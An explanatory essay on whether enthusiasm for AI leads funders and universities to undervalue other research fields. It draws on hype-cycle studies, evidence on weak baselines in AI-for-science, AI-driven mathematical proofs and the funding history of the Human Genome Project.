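# Whether enthusiasm for AI causes funders and universities to undervalue other fields of research

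## Hype, research budgets and the claim to be tested

Governments, charities and universities pay for research in hundreds of fields. They must decide how much to give each field before anyone knows the results, so their decisions depend heavily on expectations. Few subjects now raise higher expectations than artificial intelligence (AI), the building of computer systems that do work which used to need human thought. Some researchers in other fields suspect that AI receives grants, university posts and prestige because of what people hope it will achieve, while work of equal or greater value receives too little.

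The suspicion could be wrong. AI has produced real results in research, and more are coming, so moving money towards it may be sensible. A field can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, even while AI grows.

Hype here means public expectations of a technology that exceed what the evidence supports. In everyday speech the word is usually an insult, but a hyped technology may still turn out to be worthwhile. Railways, for example, were useful even though British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s.

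### How promises attract money

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about the future change what people do in the present. Its scholars set up the Expectations Network in 2002, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) laid out the approach in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. On this view, a promise about a technology attracts allies and money, which helps determine whether the technology is ever built. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises matter most when a technology's practical value has not yet been shown and it still needs continued investment.

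*After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) describes how promises attract and keep funding. Someone makes a broad promise, for example that a new material will transform batteries. Interested funders, companies and regulators turn the promise into requirements, such as a certain amount of energy per kilogram by a certain year. Money follows, and after a while people compare progress with the milestones. A shortfall does not always end the support. Promoters can offer partial evidence, change the story or move the date, and then the process starts again. In the first round there are no results, so a funder has little to go on except the promise and the reputation of whoever makes it.

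Sociologists distinguish the people who promote a technology from the people who choose among competing promises. Research funders belong to the second group, so their scepticism ought to filter those promises. But a large government programme also makes news, and investors and universities read it as an official endorsement. An agency that announces one therefore raises the expectations it will later have to judge.

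Attention also does not reliably go to the technologies with the largest effects. Pollock and Williams recall that in the 1980s industrial robots dominated public and political discussion of automation. Programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that switch machinery on and off in sequence, got far less attention but arguably changed factories more.

There is still a serious case for hype. A radical technology cannot be proven before someone pays to develop it, because proof takes time, refinement in use and often many users. A funder who insisted on evidence first would fund no radical technologies. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people who underestimate a project's difficulty start things they would otherwise have refused, and then find ways to solve the problems they meet. Pollock and Williams therefore do not assume that hype is deception. If they are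 right, expectations of AI can exceed the evidence without funders having made a mistake, since some of those expectations may come true.

### The hype cycle, and how badly it fits

Many people expect a new technology to follow the hype cycle, a supposed sequence of rising expectations, disappointment and recovery. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, drew the best-known version in 1995. Her curve plots expectations against time in five stages.

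1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or early demonstration brings heavy publicity. Often there is no product that anyone can use.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: the publicity produces some success stories, often alongside scores of failures. Some companies act, and many do not.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: trials fail to deliver, interest wanes and some producers go under. Investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early customers.
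4. Slope of Enlightenment: companies learn what the technology is good for, and second- and third-generation products appear. Conservative buyers still hold back.
5. Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, put the threshold at about 30 per cent of the intended users.

The hype cycle combines two curves. The first is a bell curve of enthusiasm, which rises and collapses early on. The second is an S-curve of performance, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Linden and Fenn argued that most technologies follow this pattern because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology", and that an ordinary technology takes five to eight years to complete the cycle.

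Their report also allows for many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but find too few users. "Phoenix" technologies keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment, and Linden and Fenn counted AI among them. They classed video on demand as a ghost, some years before streaming became a common way to watch television. So many exceptions make the scheme hard to refute. The data are also a problem, because Gartner's analysts decide by argument where each technology sits on the curve, and one of them told Pollock and Williams that the final placement was a "judgment call".

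Researchers who looked for the curve found it much less often than Gartner's account suggests. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the patterns of hype varied a lot. How well a field survived disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted, such as hopes for one project and hopes for the whole field. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies with what the firm had reported. In a 2024 article, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist extended an investor's earlier analysis of Gartner's charts. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, while many others spread without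 that cycle.

This evidence is an imperfect test. Gartner adds and drops technologies every year, so some of the missing stages may be gaps in the record. But the analysts who placed the technologies on the curve believed in it, which should have made the fit look better than it was.

Because of this poor fit, nobody can assume that a trough is coming that will send money back to other fields, or infer from great excitement about AI that funders are now spending too much on it. The stages also describe companies buying products, and a grant programme has no such customers. AI does not occupy a single place on the curve either. In its latest hype cycle for AI, Gartner lists some technologies that have matured and others that are accelerating faster than expected. It adds that worries about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, have moved from what the models can do to whether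 applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

### How research money is divided

Excitement about AI need not reduce excitement about other fields, such as nuclear fusion. Pollock and Williams point out that industry analysts track hundreds of hyped technologies at once, and one can rise without another collapsing. But an AI laboratory and a fusion laboratory may compete for grants from the same budget, so funding one can leave less for the other.

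Most public research money starts as an appropriation, a sum that a legislature votes to an agency or department. The agency then divides it among programmes. Some becomes directed funding, which supports topics that the funder or the government chose in advance, for example through a call for proposals on AI in medicine. Some becomes investigator-led funding, for which researchers propose their own topics and other specialists usually select proposals by peer review. Universities may also receive block grants, which they spend as they see fit. In Britain, a formula based largely on periodic assessments of research quality determines the size of these grants. The United States has no such general federal grant, and its universities rely on state money, student fees, gifts and the overhead they charge on research grants.

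Enthusiasm can enter at any of these points, but it is much easier to see at some than at others. When ministers set aside a sum for AI, the decision appears in a budget document. When reviewers on an open panel favour proposals that mention AI, funding can shift in the same way without anyone having decided that it should. The shift is even harder to trace when a university uses its block grant to hire in AI after a botanist retires. A study that counts only directed programmes will therefore miss part of any movement towards AI, while one that counts every grant with "AI" in the title will also include existing work relabelled under a fashionable name.

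If the total research budget stays flat, any increase in AI funding reduces funding for other fields by the same amount. If the total grows, funding for other fields changes by the growth minus AI's increase, so it falls only if AI's increase is larger than the growth. Supporters of big programmes often say that the programme itself makes the growth large, because politicians who would never have voted more money for science in general will vote it for something exciting. Where that is true, the programme has brought in additional money that no other field would otherwise have received. Where the budget was going to grow anyway, other fields have lost a share of the growth, even though none of their budgets has fallen.

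A flat budget is tighter than it looks. Inflation reduces how much research it buys each year, and because grants run for several years, much of the money is already committed. Suppose an agency has 100 million to spend and has promised 75 million of it to existing projects. If it moves 5 million of the remainder to AI, it shifts only 5 per cent of its budget but a fifth of the money available for new awards, which first-time applicants that year depend on.

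### What counts as AI research

"AI research" refers to at least three kinds of work in budgets and surveys, and who loses depends on which kind is meant.

Building AI means devising new methods, training models and designing the chips and software they run on. Most of this work belongs to computer science and engineering. If a research council funds more of it from a fixed budget, other disciplines get less.

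Using AI in another science does not necessarily take money away from that science. Suppose an ecologist wins a grant of one million to survey birds and spends 200,000 of it on a model that recognises species from sound recordings. A funder that counts the whole grant as AI will report one million spent on AI, though ecology has lost nothing. An established field within ecology can still lose funding, however. If grants for automatic recording replace grants for people who can identify birds in the wild, ecology's total stays the same while the established field shrinks. An established field here means a line of research that has its own methods, training and facilities, existed before the enthusiasm for AI, and does not depend on AI.

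Research on AI's effects includes economic studies of what AI does to wages, legal work on liability and psychological studies of how pupils use chatbots. The money for this work stays in economics, law and psychology, but the topics change. An economist who studies AI and wages has less time for, say, pensions. Research on the safety of AI systems belongs only partly in this category, since some of it examines what the systems do to people and some changes how engineers build them.

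A figure for the growth of "AI research" that mixes all of these says very little about what other disciplines have lost.

### Displacement, undervaluing and a general cut

Displacement occurs when one field loses money, posts or attention because another gains them. Undervaluing a field means giving it less than its likely results justify, compared with what the same money would yield elsewhere. People often complain of both together, but either can occur alone.

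Suppose a small country's research council spends 100 million a year: 20 million on AI, 10 million on soil science and 70 million on everything else. Here are four things that might happen the following year, with figures in millions.

| What happens | Total | AI | Soil science | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council moves money from soil science to AI | 100 | 24 | 6 | 70 |
| The government cuts every field by a tenth | 90 | 18 | 9 | 63 |
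| The government makes the same cut, but the council protects AI | 90 | 20 | 7 | 63 |
| The government adds new money for AI only | 104 | 24 | 10 | 70 |

When a research council moves 4 million from soil science to AI, it displaces soil research. Whether it also undervalues soil research depends on what the money would have achieved in each field. If the soil laboratories had run short of good ideas and the AI groups had plenty, the council chose well and did not undervalue soil science, though the soil scientists may resent the loss.

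If the council cuts every field by a tenth, soil science loses 1 million for reasons unrelated to AI. A soil scientist whose laboratory closes that year may well blame AI, but would be wrong. If the council protects AI from the cut, soil science loses 3 million. It would have lost 1 million anyway, so only the other 2 million count as displacement. Calculating that figure requires a judgement about what the council would have done if nobody had been excited about AI, which its accounts don't show.

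If the 4 million for AI is new money that the government would not have spent on other research, it takes nothing from other fields. The council may still have undervalued soil science if one of those millions would have produced more in a soil laboratory than in an AI group.

### The claim as four premises

The full claim, that enthusiasm for AI causes funders and universities to undervalue other fields and that research is worse off for it, breaks into four premises:

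1. Expectations of AI exceed its marginal return to research.
2. Those expectations move money, posts and prestige towards AI.
3. What AI gains comes out of other fields.
4. What those fields lose is worth more than what AI gains, or is hard to rebuild.

The marginal return in premise 1 is the extra results that the next unit of money would produce, not the total worth of a field. AI could be the most valuable subject in science and still receive too much money if its best projects already have all they can use. Even if predictions about AI are absurd, it could deserve more money than it gets, provided that a modest version of those predictions would produce more than the alternatives. Foolish forecasts and brilliant results are therefore both weak evidence about premise 1.

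Research funding should follow results, so premise 2 holds only if excitement about AI causes some of the funding instead. The two causes are hard to separate because a good result also raises expectations. It helps to look at the timing of funding changes, and at whether researchers change their topics or only their vocabulary when a new call for proposals comes out.

Budget figures can test premise 3 more directly than the other premises, but they must be compared with what would have happened otherwise. If premise 3 is false, so is the complaint that AI took other people's grants, though enthusiasm may still have directed new money to AI that would have been better spent elsewhere. If premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, other fields have lost money and research as a whole has gained as a result.

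Either half of premise 4 is enough, and the second half can hold even if AI is a good investment. A council might get more from AI this year than from the field it cut and still regret the decision in ten years. A computing project that stops can often restart later on better machines. But if someone has measured a lake every week since 1970 and the measurements stop for three years, no later grant can recover the missing data, and the technician who knew how to take the measurements may have found other work.

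## Whether expectations of AI run ahead of what it returns to research

Premise 1 is that people expect more from AI than additional spending on it would produce. Some widely cited claims about AI in science turned out to be exaggerated, but in 2026 AI also solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Funders have to act on some estimate of AI's returns, so it helps to know first the consequences of a wrong estimate.

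### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose a funder divides 100 units of money between AI and one other field. Each field's output equals a productivity constant times the square root of its funding, so doubling its output takes four times the money. The constant is 1 for AI and 2 for the other field.

The funder gets the most research when the last unit of money produces the same amount in both fields. With square roots, that happens when the money is split in proportion to the squares of the constants, here 1 to 4. AI should get 20 and the other field 80, for a total output of √20 + 2√80, or about 22.4.

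Now suppose press releases lead the funder to believe, wrongly, that AI's constant is 2. The two fields look equally good, so the funder gives each 50. Output falls to 21.2, about 5 per cent below the best possible. One more unit of money would produce twice as much in the other field as in AI, but the total loss is small because both fields still have a fair amount of money.

If AI's constant really is 2 and the funder makes the opposite mistake of keeping the old split, output is again about 5 per cent below the best possible.

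| AI's true constant | Money for AI / other field | Output | Best possible output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 80 | 22.4 | 22.4 | none |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 21.2 | 22.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 / 50 | 28.3 | 28.3 | none |
| 2 | 20 / 80 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 5% |

A funder that moves its budget from 20/80 to 50/50 could be making a mistake or correcting one. Only evidence about the constants can show which.

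Larger errors reduce output disproportionately. A funder who believes that AI's constant is 6 when it is really 1 will split the money 90/10 and lose 29 per cent of the possible output. The square-root assumption also keeps the losses fairly small. If output rose with the 0.9 power of the money, so that returns diminished very slowly, a funder who wrongly thought the two fields equal would lose about 20 per cent instead of 5. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much people overrate AI, and in which kinds of research.

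### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

The best-documented case of overstatement comes from physics and engineering. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary across space and time. Few of the equations that matter to engineers can be solved exactly, so numerical analysts have spent decades developing ways to approximate the solutions by computer. More recently, other researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster, and many have reported enormous speed-ups.

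McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined whether articles had compared neural networks fairly with conventional methods on equations related to fluids. The network did better in 76 of the 82 articles they collected. To count as fair, a comparison had to hold either accuracy or running time equal and use a conventional method that was efficient for the equation. Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79 per cent, failed at least one of these conditions.

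The first rule matters because any conventional solver runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Researchers would run a solver at high resolution to produce training data, train a network that gave less accurate answers, and then compare the network's speed with that of the high-resolution run. The same solver could also run many times faster than that if it used a coarser grid.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, and the conventional method did better in seven of them. One network that had been 24 times faster than the original conventional method was 10 times slower than the stronger one. The method from the most cited article in the set still did better than the conventional method, but its advantage shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7.

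Abstracts also rarely mentioned negative results. Of 232 that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim looked separately at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular design that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers at this task. Only 5 of those abstracts mentioned relative speed or computing requirements, compared with 61 of the 76 from articles in which the network reportedly outperformed a conventional solver.

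A weak baseline misleads funders by making AI look better and numerical analysis look worse. McGreivy and Hakim warned that unchecked optimism could lead to a "misallocation of research priorities", though they did not measure budgets. They blamed both good intentions and bad incentives, since people who work on machine learning for science want it to help, and their careers depend on the presumption that it will. McGreivy had been one of those people, and in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* he described using AI in his own plasma physics research and being disappointed.

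Even a fair race leaves out part of the cost. Somebody has to produce the training data, usually by running a conventional solver many times, and then train the network. The number of problems the network must solve before it saves anything is:

(cost of training data + cost of training) ÷ (cost of one conventional solution − cost of one neural solution)

A neural network trained on 1,000 conventional solutions, each taking at least as much computation as the one the network replaces, has to produce more than 1,000 solutions before it saves any computation overall. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured this break-even point for fluid seeping through a porous material and found that it was more than 30,000 solutions for errors below 1 per cent. They also re-examined the article that introduced the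 Fourier neural operator, one of the best-known designs. In its showcase application, the network was 440 times faster per solution, but only about 1.5 times faster when they counted all the computing time.

Some users do need tens of thousands of solutions, for example to screen car designs. Huang and Stuart's *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) therefore compared neural networks with well-chosen conventional solvers without counting the resources used to train the networks. It tested them on three problems: flow through porous ground, a swirling fluid, and air pressure on the surface of a vehicle. On all three, the networks ran faster when low or moderate accuracy was enough, but conventional solvers did better when accuracy had to be high.

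The ten repeated comparisons may also have understated AI's usefulness. Most used simple problems in one or two dimensions, and Zhang, Marwah and Roberts (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, found signs that neural solvers become more worthwhile as problems get harder. The original review also stopped in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate. Neural solvers are useful in engineering, but for a much narrower range of problems than the early articles led readers to expect.

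### The disavowed study of materials discovery

Numerical analysts could rerun the comparisons in fluid dynamics, but an influential estimate of AI's effect on a whole research laboratory turned out to rest on data that nobody could vouch for.

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 per cent more new materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and generated 17 per cent more product innovations. Such figures would be convenient for a funder seeking a fixed measure of how much AI adds to research.

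Six months later, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, added that economists had already discussed it extensively, though no refereed journal had published it. They spoke out because they feared it was affecting projections of what AI would do for science.

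The episode removes one piece of evidence that AI helps chemists find materials, but leaves open whether it does. Any forecast that relied on the 44 per cent figure needs redoing. The episode also shows how quickly a welcome result can spread, since economists were building on this one before any referee had approved it.

### Where AI's results have held up

The broadest comparison so far is more favourable to AI. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, gathered 2,507 head-to-head comparisons from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 across 27 disciplines. They divided older methods into traditional statistics, which finds patterns in data without neural networks, and scientific computing, which simulates a system from known physical or mathematical laws, as the conventional fluid solvers do. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with each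 outcome.

| When AI replaces the older method, it is | Traditional statistics | Scientific computing | Scientific computing, 2020–24 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| better and cheaper | 13.9 | 41.1 | 49.5 |
| better but more expensive | 59.6 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| worse but cheaper | 2.8 | 44.8 | 34.8 |
| worse and more expensive | 23.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

AI used to be mainly a substitute for scientific computing methods that needed less computation but gave worse answers. Since 2020, it has given better answers than those methods in more than half of the comparisons. Compared with statistical methods, AI usually gives better answers but needs more computation, and in nearly a quarter of cases it needs more computation and gives worse answers.

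The results also vary widely between disciplines. AI was better and cheaper in 38 per cent of comparisons in the earth and space sciences but in only 8 per cent in the life sciences. In engineering, it was worse and more expensive in 39 per cent. A funder who applies the average to every discipline will overpay in some and underpay in others.

These figures probably overstate AI's benefits, because they come from the kind of published paper that McGreivy and Hakim found unreliable. Manso and colleagues used whatever baseline each paper had chosen, so part of the improvement since 2020 could come from weaker baselines. Probably not all of it does, since Huang and Stuart found large gains in speed against strong ones. Only about half of the comparisons that Manso and colleagues used gave numbers for the computing required, and some counted only the running of a finished model. In one of their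 examples, a network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the usual method, with somewhat larger errors, but that figure excludes training time.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because past failures to solve an old open problem provide a baseline. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. A proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics followed in September, hundreds more solutions in October, and on 20 November a proof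 of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in the field.

Companies choose which successes to announce, and Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that they often leave out the failed attempts, the human help and the computing costs. The First Proof project, which Tao describes, avoids most of these omissions. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and experts refereed the answers from four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Computing costs ranged from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

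Mathematics also has a case of hype that came true. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in October 2025 some OpenAI researchers boasted of mathematical breakthroughs by an earlier model, GPT-5, and met a backlash. Seven months later, an OpenAI model produced a breakthrough that mathematicians accepted. A funder who had taken the backlash as proof that AI could not do research mathematics would have been wrong.

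These successes are still weak evidence of how large AI's marginal return is. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company whose model worked on the Riemann proof, built their systems largely with private money, and OpenAI has announced free access to its best models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. A research council therefore gets much of the benefit without paying for the development. If it spends another million on building AI, the return is only what the companies would not have produced anyway. The money may be better spent on people who can use the models well, many of whom work in departments of mathematics or biology.

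Expectations of AI have therefore been too high in some areas, such as fluid simulation, and too low in others. Anyone who dismissed the idea in 2025 that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a year underrated it. Premise 1 fails as a claim about AI in general, but it can still be true of particular programmes, and a funder would have to check each one.

### What AI takes from older fields

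The square-root example assumes that AI and the other field are independent, so cutting one does not affect the other's productivity. This assumption is false for several of AI's greatest successes.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, and a database of its predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind trained the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories have deposited experimentally determined structures since 1971. The archive held well over 100,000 structures by the time of training.

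AlphaFold also depended on earlier methods. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to statistical work in the 1990s and 2000s on biological sequences, which created data repositories, mathematical models and routines for aligning related sequences. Such an alignment shows which positions in a protein tend to change together, and those positions often touch in the folded shape. Researchers now use comparable methods to design new proteins, so protein design also depends on that earlier statistical work.

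Weather forecasting has a similar history. The new AI models rival or beat the leading conventional forecasts and take far less computing to run. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, learned from about four decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Meteorologists produce it by using a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Without that model, GraphCast would have had no complete record to learn from. It also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a conventional forecasting centre prepares.

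*The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) points out that researchers usually train neural solvers for physical equations on the output of a conventional numerical solver, then test them on more output from the same solver. The conventional solver makes small errors, and the network learns those along with the physics. A good score therefore shows that the network imitates the solver well, but checking whether it also describes the real system takes an exact solution, a better solver or a measurement.

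Crediting AlphaFold entirely to AI overstates the return on AI research and understates the return on structural biology, which spent half a century producing the protein structures AlphaFold was trained on. But those structures will remain available whatever happens to next year's grants. Their past usefulness does not prove that new structures are worth paying for, or that AI has made older fields more valuable.

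How AI changes the value of further research by older methods depends on whether that research competes with AI or supplies it with data. Economists would call the two cases substitutes and complements, and the same laboratory can do both kinds of work. AlphaFold has lowered the value of measuring another protein that closely resembles thousands in the archive, because a prediction will often do. It has probably raised the value of measuring proteins that it predicts badly, since those measurements help correct the model as well as answer the biologist's question. In meteorology, routine physics-based forecasts now compete with AI forecasts that are cheaper to run, while satellites and balloons supply data for both.

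Huang and Stuart found that extra training data improved their networks less and less, and sometimes never got them to the required accuracy. A field that supplies data can therefore lose value once more of the usual data no longer improves the models much, and regain it when somebody needs the models to work on something new.

Shifting too much money to AI can reduce output far more if AI depends on the field that loses the money. In the earlier case, AI and the other field both have a constant of 2, so the best split is 50/50, which yields 28.3. If the funder gives AI 80 and the other field 20, output drops to 26.8, a loss of 5 per cent. But if the other field supplies AI's data and can no longer supply enough with so little money, AI's constant might fall to 1.5. Output would then drop to 22.4, a loss of 21 per cent. The damage would take years to appear, because the models could keep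 using the old data for a while.

### What a mathematician's grant is worth

Mathematics is the hardest case, because AI does what the profession rewards most. A grant in mathematics mostly pays for people's time, much of which used to go into proving theorems. If a machine can prove them for a few hundred dollars each, the grant might seem to have lost most of its value.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at producing new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that many younger researchers now wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense.

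Tao argues that proving a theorem has always been only the first of five stages. Somebody must then check the proof, explain it clearly, get other mathematicians to absorb it, and work it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. He considers the last stage the most valuable and notes that many applications become feasible only after it. For centuries proofs were scarce, so universities and prize committees rewarded whoever produced them. When proofs become abundant, they accumulate faster than mathematicians can complete the later stages.

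This changes the value of a grant. Suppose that mathematicians can prove 40 important results a year and properly absorb 50. Funding another person to prove theorems would then add more to what the field learns than funding someone to explain them, which would add nothing. If AI raised the number of proofs to 1,000 a year, mathematicians would be unable to absorb 950 of them. Another proof would only add to the backlog, and another person who could explain proofs would be very valuable.

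The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the result certain but taught mathematicians very little. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts that the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day. Nobody had read all of it, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

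Events over the next ten days both support and complicate Tao's argument. One group rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, published a 265-page exposition and then a 45-page outline of the shorter version. About ninety people worked through a rival 940-page proof, which its author had written without AI, and found 293 false statements in it. Tao wants the profession to value this later-stage work more, but AI did much of it too. Three models wrote Rubinstein's exposition at his direction, and the ninety referees used coding agents.

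The extra value placed on human explanation may therefore not last. Tao thinks that AI still explains proofs unevenly, with too much detail on trivial steps and too little on the new idea, but he expects it to improve. He also argues that a proof can be too polished. When a human author labours over a lemma or apologises for a clumsy step, the reader learns where the difficulty lies, and an AI that polishes every line equally removes that signal.

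Others defend the grant with an argument that would hold however much AI improved. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems were always a by-product. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, even deny that something counts as a proof unless it gives people insight. That is too strong as a definition, since the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument. It is more persuasive as an account of what a grant is for, because if the public pays so that people will understand mathematics, a machine cannot provide that understanding by itself.

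An agency that supports mathematics for engineering or cryptography wants theorems it can use, and an engineer can rely on a checked theorem without knowing why it holds. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) rejects a mathematics without AI partly because anyone who cares about applications has to accept results that AI helped to find. The same essay still defends work that people do out of curiosity. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and he did not expect one for many years. Number theory now underlies public-key cryptography, and satellite navigation has to correct for relativity. When benefits take decades to arrive, a funder that replaced curious mathematicians with AI could not find out for a long time whether the replacement had worked.

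Mathematics also supplies AI with training material, as structural biology did. The models learned from textbooks and papers in which generations of mathematicians had reorganised one another's results, and Tao observes that AI's success depends on that work. If nobody digests the new proofs, later models will have many correct arguments to learn from but few good theories.

The grants that have lost the most value pay specialists to race to prove the next theorem with methods that AI can already apply. Grants that train people to choose problems, judge results and rebuild a theory around them are probably worth more than in 2025, because there are so many more results to judge. Grants for mathematics in the United States have fallen, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI, and a general cut takes money from both kinds alike.

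## Whether a favoured programme brings its own money: the genome, the collider and the brain

Premise 3 is that other fields lose what AI gains. AI budgets are still changing, but researchers made the same complaint about three large projects that have since ended: the Human Genome Project, the Superconducting Super Collider and the Human Brain Project. For each, we can ask where the money came from and what happened to neighbouring fields.

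### The genome project and the protests of 1990

The Human Genome Project set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. Its promoters said the sequence would make it faster and cheaper to find the genes involved in disease. The Department of Energy proposed the project and ran the US effort with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Both agencies had a separate budget line for the project by fiscal year 1988. Cook-Deegan, in *The Human Genome Project* (1991), considered this the pivotal event in its adoption.

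In early 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, sent colleagues across the country a letter, *The human genome project*, that called the project "mediocre science, terrible science policy". He argued that $200 million a year could support either 1,000 grants to individual laboratories, which would train students, or about ten sequencing centres, which would train technicians. He asked for 5,000 letters of protest. According to Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, 55 researchers from 33 institutions wrote to the acting director of the NIH. One of them was Cukierman (1990), an assistant professor who had just learned that the NIH could not afford to fund his application, although it had been rated outstanding to excellent.

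Rechsteiner's division was sound, since an average NIH grant cost about $208,000 a year, but he overstated what biologists stood to lose. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Funding* puts the two agencies' combined spending at $86.7 million in 1990 and shows that it did not pass $200 million until 1995. Almost a third of the 1990 sum was the Department of Energy's and would not have gone to NIH grants. The other $59.5 million would have funded about 290 of them. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), ordinary project grants took 70 per cent of the NIH's genome money in 1990 and centres took 14 per cent. The centres' share had risen to 61 per cent by 1999, so Rechsteiner was right about the project's direction, though wrong about its state at the time.

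Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, objected in *Science* that the project might cost as much as 20 per cent of all other biomedical research. Nobody knows where he got that figure, and he later gave 5 per cent at a Senate hearing. Neither figure is close to the project's share of the whole NIH budget, which can be calculated from NIH's *History of Congressional Appropriations, 1990–1999* and its continuation to 2009.

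| Fiscal year | NIH genome budget ($ million) | Whole NIH budget ($ million) | Genome share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 59.5 | 7,576 | 0.8% |
| 1992 | 104.8 | 8,922 | 1.2% |
| 1998 | 217.7 | 13,675 | 1.6% |
| 2003 | 465.0 | 27,167 | 1.7% |

Still, Davis's 5 per cent reasonably described what applicants faced. *The Gene Wars*, Cook-Deegan's later history of the project, explains that $60 million to $70 million of the 1991 request was not yet committed, equal to 4 or 5 per cent of the NIH's money for new and competing grants.

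That pool was small for a reason unrelated to the genome project. In 1986 the NIH began awarding longer grants so that researchers could spend less time applying for them. Between 1982 and 1990 the average grant lengthened from 3.3 to 4.3 years and its yearly cost nearly doubled. The share of the budget committed to existing grants rose from 67 per cent in 1985 to 76 per cent in 1990. Officials had expected longer grants to reduce the number of applications, but just as many arrived, and the proportion that succeeded fell from a third to a quarter. Young biologists were right that grants had become scarce, but cancelling the genome project would have done little to help them.

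### How much of the genome money was new

The genome project did take some money from other genetics research. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the part of the NIH that pays for much basic biology, cut its investigator-led genetics grants from $187.8 million in 1989 to $159 million in 1990, while the genome budget rose from $28.2 million to $59.5 million. The grants recovered from 1991. Geneticists could apply to the new genome office instead, but mainly for money to build maps and technology.

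Cook-Deegan estimated the lasting effect by asking what the genetics programme would have received without the genome project. If it had grown as fast as the rest of the NIH from 1987, it would have had about $255 million in 1992. It had $229.5 million, so the genome project displaced about $25 million. The genome centre had $104.9 million that year, which leaves about $80 million, or three-quarters of its budget, as additional money.

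The $80 million is an upper limit. The calculation shows that genetics and the genome project together got more than genetics alone could have expected, but the surplus might have come from cancer or heart research rather than from the Treasury. If it all came from other parts of the NIH, those parts lost less than 1 per cent of their budgets, which is too little to detect. Cook-Deegan was also not neutral, since he had telephoned contacts in 1990 to help rescue the project's budget.

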